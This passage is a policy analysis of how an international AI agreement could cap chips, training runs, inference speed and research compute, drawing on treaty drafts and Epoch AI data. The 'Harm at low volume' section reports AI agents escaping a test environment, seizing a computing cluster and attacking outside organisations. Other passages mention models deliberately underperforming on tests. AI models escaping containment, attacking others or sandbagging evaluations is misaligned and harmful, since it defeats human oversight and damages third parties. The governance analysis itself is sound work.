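That is enough for about 158 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A party that used all its chips on one run at a time could finish one every two or three days. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The party could repeat that run 31 times in the year.

The cap would have to be far lower to prevent even one run of 10^26 FLOP. A developer who spread the run over 90 days would need about 26,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3% of the allowance. A determined owner might approach full utilisation, so to make the run impossible within a year, the treaty would have to cap each party at about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or half that if the owner could train at 8-bit precision. One Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 700,000, so a cap that low would shut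 down nearly all commercial AI.

A cap of one million chips rules out the very largest runs. Even at full utilisation, a party would need more than three years to perform 10^29 FLOP.

### Idle chips and breakout time

Unlike a missile, which deters an enemy while it sits in its silo, a chip produces nothing when idle. Two parties with equal numbers of chips can therefore get very different value from them, depending on what they run and for how long.

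Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that applying arms control's "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI is a "category error". They see AI as a general-purpose capability and say states compete over its inputs: computing power, chip factories, skilled people and energy. They measure this competition in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), model weights, and the engineers and electricity that put both to use, and they say none of these can be inspected or capped. The paper was written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. According to its closing note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

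The claim is too strong, at least for GPU-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so capping the number of chips at a million also caps their use at 8.76 billion chip-hours a year.

The number of chips a party holds also determines its breakout time, which is how long it would need to finish a prohibited training run after leaving the agreement. Suppose a party uses its chips only for permitted inference, then leaves and starts a run of 10^27 FLOP. With a million H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation, it would finish in 23 days. With 100,000, it would need about 230. The 2015 nuclear agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time in the same way, by capping its centrifuges. The calculation assumes that the party can connect all its chips into one cluster, which would take longer if they were in many buildings. A use limit alone does not lengthen breakout time, because a party can obey it while buying as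 many chips as it likes.

### Civil and military uses

The same chip can analyse hospital scans in the morning and help design a missile in the afternoon. Dodge and Hochberg similarly argue that one model can produce a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They are right that inspectors could not detect a change in use by counting chips or models.

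But uranium and chlorine have civil uses too, and states have agreed to limits on both. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes AI different. The collection comes from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research organisation RAND. Its editors say the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most economically valuable work.

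In their chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because civil and military systems look almost identical and AI is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. They reject the explanation that AI is simply too general. To tell civil and military systems apart, inspectors would have to examine code and training data, which would expose secrets well beyond the activity in question. States accepted IAEA inspectors partly because a visit to a nuclear power plant revealed little about the host's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware or carry a verifiable watermark.

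This argument applies mainly to rules that permit civil uses and forbid military ones. An inspector checking a cap on ownership counts every chip, whatever its use, and does not need to see the code. But the cap restricts hospitals as well as weapons laboratories, and each government decides how to divide its allowance. A government could therefore meet the cap by taking chips away from hospitals, without reducing its military use of AI.

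### Copying weights

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but algorithms and trained models don't, because people can copy them without limit and companies have commercial reasons to spread them. Chips come closest to meeting it, but Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China and expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually.

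A limit on possessing model weights would be close to unenforceable, because an inspector who watches a technician erase 800 gigabytes of weights (400 billion weights at two bytes each) cannot tell whether another disk holds a copy. Under the INF Treaty, by contrast, crews cut missiles in half so that nobody could reuse them.

The copy still needs chips to run. Generating one token from a model of that size takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP, so an H100 at 50% utilisation can produce roughly 600 tokens a second. A party with 1,000 chips gets a thousandth of the output of a party with a million. For dangers that grow with the amount of output, the ease of copying weights is a reason to limit chips or their use instead. Other dangers may require only a few thousand tokens, such as a set of instructions for making a pathogen. No realistic cap on chips would stop someone who had the weights from producing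 that many, so the limit would have to apply before anyone trained the model.

Horowitz and Kahn add that openly available models a little behind the best may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. If so, states would have less reason to stockpile advanced chips, and a cap on stockpiles would miss many of the uses that matter. More efficient algorithms also weaken any fixed cap because they let developers do more with the same chips.

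### Growth of the chip stock

The stock of AI chips changes far faster than the number of missile silos did. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. By the end of the year, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google AI chips (TPUs) equivalent to about two million H100s, twice a party's allowance in the example above.

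If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and chips less than two years old make up 84%. A party whose stock grew at that rate would take about ten weeks to reach a ceiling set 20% above its current holdings. Negotiators who took two years to finish a treaty would have to replace the ceiling they started with.

The parties would also struggle to agree on how many chips each side has now. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and the totals include chips that have since been retired, typically after three to six years. Customs and production data suggest that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Ten per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents would be two million, well above the 1.16 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese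 companies. The two estimates cover different periods, and the first counts chips by destination while the second counts them by owner. A treaty would have to specify whether it limits the chips in a country or the chips its companies own, and the parties would have to exchange inventories, as the parties to the INF Treaty did.

Like SALT I's count of launchers, a cap that counted chips would let owners replace old chips with better ones. Broadcom's shipments in that quarter rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, so a count of chips would have missed part of the increase. Counting in H100-equivalents would capture that increase, but not improvements in memory or in the connections between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

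An AI treaty could assign a rating to each new type of chip, as START assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. The draft treaty on superintelligence partly does this by counting memory as well as computing power. But chip designs change faster than missile designs did, so a technical body would need the authority to update the ratings without renegotiating the treaty.

### The case for an ownership cap

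An ownership cap needs fewer kinds of inspection than a use limit. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models and outputs came from the process the developer claims, that they have the required properties, that known data centres are not doing unreported work, and that nobody has hidden a large data centre. They argue that under an ownership cap, inspectors need only collect declarations of ownership and look for hidden clusters, because owners may use their chips as they like.

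Inspectors would also have to count the chips at declared sites, in case a hall declared at 10,000 held 15,000. But they would not need to read code, test models or look at customers' data, which avoids most of the secrecy problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. One of the co-authors, Miles Brundage, also wrote a chapter in the Perry World House collection, where he calls for baseline safety standards and ways to verify them, so not every contributor has given up on verification.

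A rule against certain kinds of AI development requires more inspection than a cap on chips. Inspectors must first establish how a party divided its computation between development and everything else, then examine the development work in detail. For a rule about deployment, they must establish the same division and then examine the deployed systems closely.

Chips are also easier to account for than the other inputs to AI. Baker and colleagues compare these inputs by how specialised they are for large-scale AI and how much space they take up. High-end chips rate highly on both. Algorithms are fairly specialised and datasets somewhat so, but both are easy to hide. Researchers and engineers are harder to hide, but they also do other work, and many more people could learn their skills. Power stations are large and some AI data centres have their own substations, but electricity has many other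 uses, and an owner can spread chips across many sites to make their power demand less conspicuous. Water use is a poor guide because some data centres have cooling systems that need very little.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is a good objection to copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty's outright ban, but a weaker one to ceilings like those in New START. If value rises gradually, a party that hides a few per cent more chips than the ceiling allows gains only a little, and inspectors can tolerate errors that they could not accept with plutonium. Baker and colleagues likewise observe that small differences in computation tend to produce small differences in performance. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might one day give its first owner a lasting advantage,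 in which case even a small breach could matter.

Companies also don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI rents its computing power, in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A cap on the chips each company owns would bind those suppliers directly, but OpenAI could look for other suppliers with spare capacity. A cap on each country's total would prevent this within the country, but the parties would still need a rule for chips that their companies own or rent abroad.

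*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners would record their chips and where they keep them, and update the record with every sale. Concentrated ownership would make such a registry easier to set up. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so these five companies could supply most of the first entries.

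### Capping production

The parties could also limit chips before anyone buys them. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, TSMC, a company in Taiwan, manufactures almost all AI chips. It relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors at a few factories could count chips as they left, much as American inspectors watched missiles leave Votkinsk. The draft treaty on superintelligence defines chip-making equipment broadly, from the lithography machines that print circuits to the tools for testing and packaging, so the parties could regulate this equipment too.

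A chip factory's declared output should match the materials it consumed. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* (2026) converts numbers of chips into the high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and silicon wafers needed to make them. If suppliers delivered enough memory for a million chips and the factory declared making only 700,000, inspectors would have a discrepancy to investigate, as they do when plutonium is missing from a plant's accounts.

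Even under a strict production cap, the stock of chips would keep growing for years. Since the stock tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, manufacturers must have added about 13 million that year. If a treaty had frozen production at that rate from January 2026, the stock would have reached 33 million by the end of 2026 and 46 million a year later. If each chip lasted five years, the total would level off at around 65 million, when retirements matched new production.

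A production cap would delay the spread of the tracking or security features that some proposals would require in new chips. Two years into the treaty, chips made since it began would provide about 57% of computing power under the freeze, compared with 84% if sales grew 2.5-fold a year.

The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, so China would have reason to resist a freeze, as Pakistan has in the talks on fissile material. China makes some AI chips itself, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's.

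A milder alternative is a shared system of export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a system in which members would agree on a list of restricted countries, and exporters would in effect need a licence from an international authority to send chips or major components to them. According to the paper, such a system would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break the agreement.

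Dodge and Hochberg want export controls without an agreement. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts and officials would make the United States comply. Since they believe China is behind in models and chips, they think it would gain from any joint slowdown. They therefore urge the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud access and expertise. They cite estimates that the Western advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

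Their fear of cheating applies to use limits at least as much as to stockpile limits. Their own policy also requires officials to know where chips are. As evidence of weak enforcement, they cite a fraud case in Singapore over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Smuggling and remote access would undermine an ownership cap as well as export controls. But if governments can police chips well enough to deny them to China, it is hard to argue that they cannot inspect or cap computing power.

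Horowitz and Kahn expect less from export controls. They think controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, but encourage those competitors to develop substitutes. They would put more effort into international standards for the safe use of AI, on the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization, than into an inspectorate.

### Matching caps to goals

Parties with more than one goal may need more than one kind of cap. For example, a training threshold could forbid a particular run, while a cap on chip ownership could keep a party's breakout time long enough for others to respond.

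| Goal | Production cap | Ownership cap | Limit on weights held | Use limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the growth of total computing power | Yes, over several years | Yes, for the parties | No | No |
| Keep an agreed balance between parties | Only if it also allocates the chips | Yes, if it covers rented chips | No | Only while both comply |
| Prevent a training run of a given size | No | Only if the cap is very low | No | Yes, with a training threshold |
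| Lengthen breakout time | Slowly | Yes | No | No |
| Stop a finished model from spreading | No | No | In principle, but copies are easy to hide | No, though a cap on inference limits its output |
| Restrict dangerous work but not hospitals | No | No | Only for specific models | Yes, if inspectors can tell the work apart |
| Avoid inspecting code and data | Yes | Yes | No | Only in part |

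## Setting a limit on training runs

A training threshold can forbid runs that reach a given size and still leave a party's chips free for other work. Negotiators have to define what counts as a single run, choose the size limit, decide what a developer must do on reaching it, and revise it as training methods improve.

### What counts as one run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights. This includes pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. It also includes post-training, such as reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). Developers would count either the operations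 they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever was higher, so an 8-bit operation would count as much as a 16-bit one.

Some computation shapes a model without changing its weights. A developer might have one model write the text that trains another, or train fifty versions and keep the best. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts such computation only if it produces inputs that depend on the current state of the model in training. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, proposes a broader rule in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. He would count every computation that could have affected the model, including the training of any other model that supplied its data, and would stop tracing back only where a person had significantly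 changed the material.

| Activity | Erben and colleagues | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Added to the original training | Added, along with the work of preparing the data |
| Answers generated during reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Text written by another model | Does not count if other developers could reuse it | Counts, as does the training of the model that wrote it |
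| Distillation (imitating a larger "teacher" model) | The teacher's inference counts, but its training does not | Both count |
| Discarded trials | Do not count | Do not count if a person chose what to discard |

The two rules can give very different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer takes a 400-billion-weight model that cost 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has it write 10 trillion tokens of text, which takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a 20-billion-weight model on that text, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the small model's training. If the small model learned instead from the probabilities that the large one assigned to each possible next token, they would add the large model's inference, for a total of 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre would count all three amounts in both cases, for a total of nearly 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Only his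 rule would put the small model above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

Erben and colleagues don't count the computation used to generate reusable text, because such text resembles text written by people and an auditor reading a dataset can't easily tell which model wrote it. The computation per example also varies, since a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that should count. Aguirre's rule makes it harder to pass a large model's abilities to a small one without crossing the threshold, but it requires training records for other models, which often belong to other companies. The public dataset Ultrafeedback drew on 17 models, many from companies that had not disclosed how much computation they used.

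Reinforcement learning is less controversial, because a model's answers during training depend on what it can do at that moment. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

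Neither rule counts discarded trials toward the total for the model that a developer keeps. That suits the AI Act, which classifies models that companies put on the market. In a treaty meant to stop anyone from creating a dangerous model, a discarded version matters too, because its weights may still be stored. The draft agreement applies its thresholds to every run, whether or not the developer keeps the resulting model, and treats a large search over training settings as a run in itself.

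A developer might also divide one large run into several smaller ones. If a company trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one, the total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component if the company used the models as starting points for a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some parts of the model for each token. They accept that this could let a developer hide computation, though they see no evidence that developers would do so. The draft agreement may have a similar gap in its limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. The limit applies to each run, so ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on one model would each comply, and the articles that set the limit contain no rule on whether successive rounds add up.

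Even with agreed rules, a training run's total compute is an estimate. A developer can calculate it from the chips used and their running time, or from the number of weights and tokens. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose requiring developers to report both figures and using the geometric mean. An inspector whose estimates had errors of that size could not confidently tell a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP from one of 1.1 × 10^24. A party accused of narrowly exceeding a limit of 10^24 could dispute the charge, as Moscow disputed American estimates of its nuclear tests.

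### Declare, seek approval or refrain

Existing law and the main proposals set thresholds at very different levels and attach different duties to them. The last column of the table shows how long a run at each threshold would take on 10,000 H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | Duty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft agreement | Report the run and obtain approval | 33 minutes |
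| 10^23 | Draft agreement, post-training only | Refrain | 5.6 hours |
| 10^24 | Draft agreement | Refrain | 2.3 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission and manage the risks | 23 days |
| 10^25 | Keep the Future Human | Register the run | 23 days |
| 10^27 | Keep the Future Human | Refrain | 6.3 years |

Under the AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Erben and colleagues think a company usually knows enough to notify shortly before pre-training begins, once it has fixed the design and committed the chips. Regulators would then hear of the run before most of the computation takes place, but would not yet have a model to test. The study recommends raising the threshold to 10^26, because regulators could not properly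 examine every model above 10^25. Its projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 such models.

Under the draft agreement, controls would begin much earlier. Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to give an international technical body its training code, access to its data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from the United States and China would be at the site, and either could refuse permission. The developer could use only training techniques on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the technical body could order a pause. It could also make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

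These numbers are far below current practice. Grok 4's training took about 500 times the prohibited amount, and by the draft's count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Many have openly available weights that nobody can recall, so the draft limits post-training to prevent large modifications instead. Small modifications can still matter. According to Erben and colleagues, one round of post-training on Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That much compute is a two-hundredth of the draft's post-training limit and too little to require a report.

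The four authors would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They instead set a limit on the scale of training, below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous given the algorithms of 2025, with a margin for better algorithms. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), one of the four, compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, where a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should brake early.

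How early to set the limit depends on how likely one thinks the cliff is. The paper argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. It acknowledges that its plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The plan would also create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, although the paper contends that an unrestricted race would carry a greater risk of that. A government that considered extinction very unlikely would have little reason to accept these losses and risks.

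A declaration-only agreement would require much less of states. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Daley examines a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China would declare every run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it. A run of any size would be legal if declared, so each side would get warning of what the other was building without either having to stop. A declaration threshold can also tolerate more measurement error than a prohibition, because a developer who is unsure whether a run will cross the threshold can declare it anyway, while a developer close to a prohibited size has to cut the run short or risk a breach.

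Daley's deal depends on both governments expecting a small lead in AI to be temporary. If the leader expects a decisive and lasting advantage, it has no incentive to take part, because warning its rival would weaken that advantage. Scher argues that even the leader might accept a ban, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would kill its builders along with everyone else. The choice between declaration and prohibition therefore depends partly on whether governments see advanced AI as an advantage or a danger to its owner.

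### How better algorithms change a fixed threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, through better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods. This is called algorithmic progress. The draft agreement uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of average progress.

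To compare runs from different years, one can convert each into effective computation, the amount that would have produced an equally capable model with the algorithms of a starting year:

effective computation = actual computation × (annual gain)^years

If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the starting date is equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the starting date, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models over time. The rate of progress is uncertain. Erben and colleagues point out that measuring it at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so negotiators should also consider faster progress. The table covers gains of 3, 6 and 16 times a year. Its last column gives the time that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored, would need to complete a run at the lowered threshold, at 8-bit precision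 and 50% utilisation.

| Gain per year | Effective computation allowed by a fixed 10^24 threshold after two years | Threshold that would restore the original limit | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 (9 times as much) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 (36 times) | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 (256 times) | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3 days |

At the start, the same 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why the draft treats them as safe to leave alone. Two years later, at the fastest rate in the table, they could train an equally capable model in a few days. By then, the prohibition would have to apply below the level at which developers currently need to report a run. Inspectors would also have to find and monitor much smaller groups of chips.

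### Revising the number

A regulator who wants to track the most advanced models has to raise the threshold instead. Erben and colleagues note that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continues, a threshold meant to catch only the top 10 or 20 models has to rise 16- to 25-fold in two years. Over the same period, a threshold meant to hold capability constant has to fall to a ninth of its original level, even at the slowest rate in the table. Erben and colleagues favour tracking the leading models, partly because a falling threshold would catch many older models that regulators had already judged harmless. They also allow for the possibility that society will learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous.

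Raising the threshold each year to keep pace with the industry suits a duty to declare training runs, but it would gradually undo a ban. If the parties did this with a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, the ban would not hold any developer back for long.

Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest known run. If Grok 4's training run were the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Companies would find it hard to plan around such a formula and might time their disclosures to influence the threshold. The study recommends continuing assessment by a permanent expert body, with reviews twice a year. With a threefold annual gain, a threshold drifts by a factor of 1.7 between reviews, and with a 16-fold gain, by a factor of four.

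Aguirre would let an international agency lower his cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove that larger models were safe. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, agreed to keep it. Either government could therefore block a lower threshold that would stop a run it wanted to finish.

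### Restricting research on algorithms

To slow the drift, MIRI's draft would also restrict research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would cover methods for training across scattered groups of chips, as well as work on better AI chips and ways of making them, since more efficient chips are easier to hide. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research may continue under monitoring and which is banned. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

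That boundary would be hard to draw, because a cheaper way to train a medical model may work equally well for a general one. The division could redraw the boundary as methods changed, so a legal research project might become illegal.

The ban would also be difficult to verify, because algorithms are easier to hide than chips. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside organisations that used to develop AI. It estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. These checks also assume that people do most of the research. If AI models did it instead, inspectors would have to find out what those models were working on.

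Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. An American ban on AI research would probably be challenged on the same grounds.

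The paper accepts that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defends its ban because capability depends on both computation and algorithms, and limiting one leaves the other free to grow. Without the research ban, the parties would have to lower the threshold repeatedly or accept that it would permit more capable models each year.

### More computation at inference

A developer can also make a finished model perform better by using more computation each time it runs. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it may produce many answers and have a program pick the best. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem in 5% of attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The developer has used 50 times as much inference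 but no additional training, so the model is no closer to a training threshold.

Targeted post-training also weakens the link between size and ability. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-weight model whose accuracy on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% as much computation as its original training. Models had previously needed around 34 billion weights to reach 80% on that test. But small models trained this way seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of problem. A ban on large training runs may therefore still limit general ability but fail to limit particular skills, including dangerous ones.

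The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds rest on an unreliable relationship between computation and capability, and that regulators had set them without a clear scientific basis. Erben and colleagues accept much of this but still consider training computation the best measure available before a model exists. Regulators can test abilities only after training, and a developer can deliberately make a model underperform. A limit on the cost of training would need frequent adjustment as computation became cheaper.

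They also reply that the threshold does not have to catch every dangerous model, because the AI Act lets the Commission designate models below it based on their capabilities or impact. That answers Hooker's objection within EU law, but a treaty that relied only on a FLOP threshold would have no way to include those models. They add that most extra inference happens after a developer has released the model, so a rule aimed at developers does not cover it.

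The draft agreement concedes that heavier use of inference may undermine a plan based on limiting large training runs. It says its thresholds would suffice if governments adopted them soon, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence through inference alone. Once developers have trained a model that can, a training threshold can no longer prevent that model from being created, and the parties would have to control what it does when it runs.

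## Setting a limit on inference and on computing for AI research

Once a capable model exists, a treaty can still limit how fast it runs or how much computing power its owner uses to build its successor.

### A speed limit for one AI system

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which an AI system may run at 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching that speed would take 100,000 H100-equivalents at their peak rate, or 200,000 at 50% utilisation. A system running at the speed cap would match the computation of the largest permitted training run in about 116 days, and could do three times as much in a year.

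Aguirre wants the two caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. The training cap restricts how capable a model can become, and the speed cap restricts how much work it can do before people have time to react. The speed cap is still high enough that a system running a model of 400 billion weights could produce 125 million tokens a second, as much as 2.5 million copies of the model each writing 50 tokens a second. Aguirre accepts that unless such caps are quite low, they are unlikely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society.

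The cap also requires a definition of what counts as one system. Aguirre divides the computation used to produce an output by the time since the previous output in the series. For a model running steadily, Keep the Future Human treats the result as roughly the speed of the whole cluster. The Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, could then reach seven times the cap just by serving customers with a single model. But Aguirre counts only computation that could have affected the output, and the answer one customer gets does not normally depend on what another customer asked. On that reading, a million separate conversations count as a million small systems, and the cap matters only when many copies work together. This suits his purpose better, but an inspector would have to find out which copies were exchanging information.

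The two caps may also overlap. Aguirre's main text applies the 10^27 limit to all the computation that goes into an output, which would include the system's own earlier inference. An agent that ran at the speed limit and always built on its previous work would then reach that limit within 116 days. His appendix applies the limit to training alone, so the same agent could run indefinitely.

Aguirre would enforce the speed limit partly through the chips. Each chip could hold a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. A chip could also be licensed for a fixed amount of computation, then stop working until a remote "governor" renewed the licence. Clusters capable of more than 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100-equivalents, would need these regular renewals.

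Like a fixed training threshold, a fixed limit on computing speed becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the computation needed to run language models fell at that rate, the cap would allow nearly 16 times as much useful output after three years. To bring useful output back to its original limit, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 6,400 H100-equivalents. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would let more people buy a cluster of that size.

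### Harm at low volume

Some harm takes very little computation. In July 2026, copies of unreleased OpenAI models together broke out of an isolated test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. They then attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, cites the attack as evidence that companies already struggle to control new models.

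If each of the 1,200 agents ran a 400-billion-weight model at 50 tokens a second, together they performed about 4.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is about a two-thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and fifty H100s could do it at their peak rate. The real models may have been several times larger or faster, but the total would still be far below the cap. A speed limit low enough to prevent such an attack would also stop a medium-sized company from running a chatbot.

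Limits on the amount of computation work best against dangers that require a lot of it. AI research is the main example, because researchers have to run many experiments on many chips to find out which ideas work.

### How companies divide their computing power

Judging a limit on computing for AI research requires knowing how much computing power companies use for it now. They don't have to publish this, and the existing estimates rest on little evidence. IFP wants companies to disclose, among other things, a breakdown of their computing by task.

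*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives an example of what a company might disclose. In the example, 64% of computing power goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable, and 19% goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean made up these figures to illustrate the form of a disclosure.

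Final training runs may account for only about 10% of the computation used for research and development, according to an estimate for one company in one year. The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof, June 2026) cites this estimate and warns that the ratio may change. Failed runs, small experiments and generating training data make up most of the rest. If both the 10% and the illustrative 64% held for one company, its final training runs would take about 6% of its chips' time. A training threshold would restrict that 6% and leave the company free to continue most of its research.

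Some evidence suggests that a shortage of chips holds research back. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year and peaked in August, as use of Codex, its coding agent, grew. It described computing power as a constraint on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. If AI models can write the code for an experiment in minutes, researchers will more often have to wait for chips to run it on. A limit on research computing would then slow them more than it would today.

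### Minimum shares for customers and safety

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, proposes requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on inference for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable. The proposal is for American companies, but the group thinks it would also suit an international agreement. In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a looser version that would cap capabilities research at 15% from January 2027, and they also used a 20% cap as an illustration.

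| Use | Larsen and Dean's example today | Their example with a 20% cap | AI Futures Project's minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | At most 5% |
| Customer work that also feeds training | 2% | 1% | Forbidden |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% | At least 70% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% | At least 25% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% | Not specified |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | Not specified |

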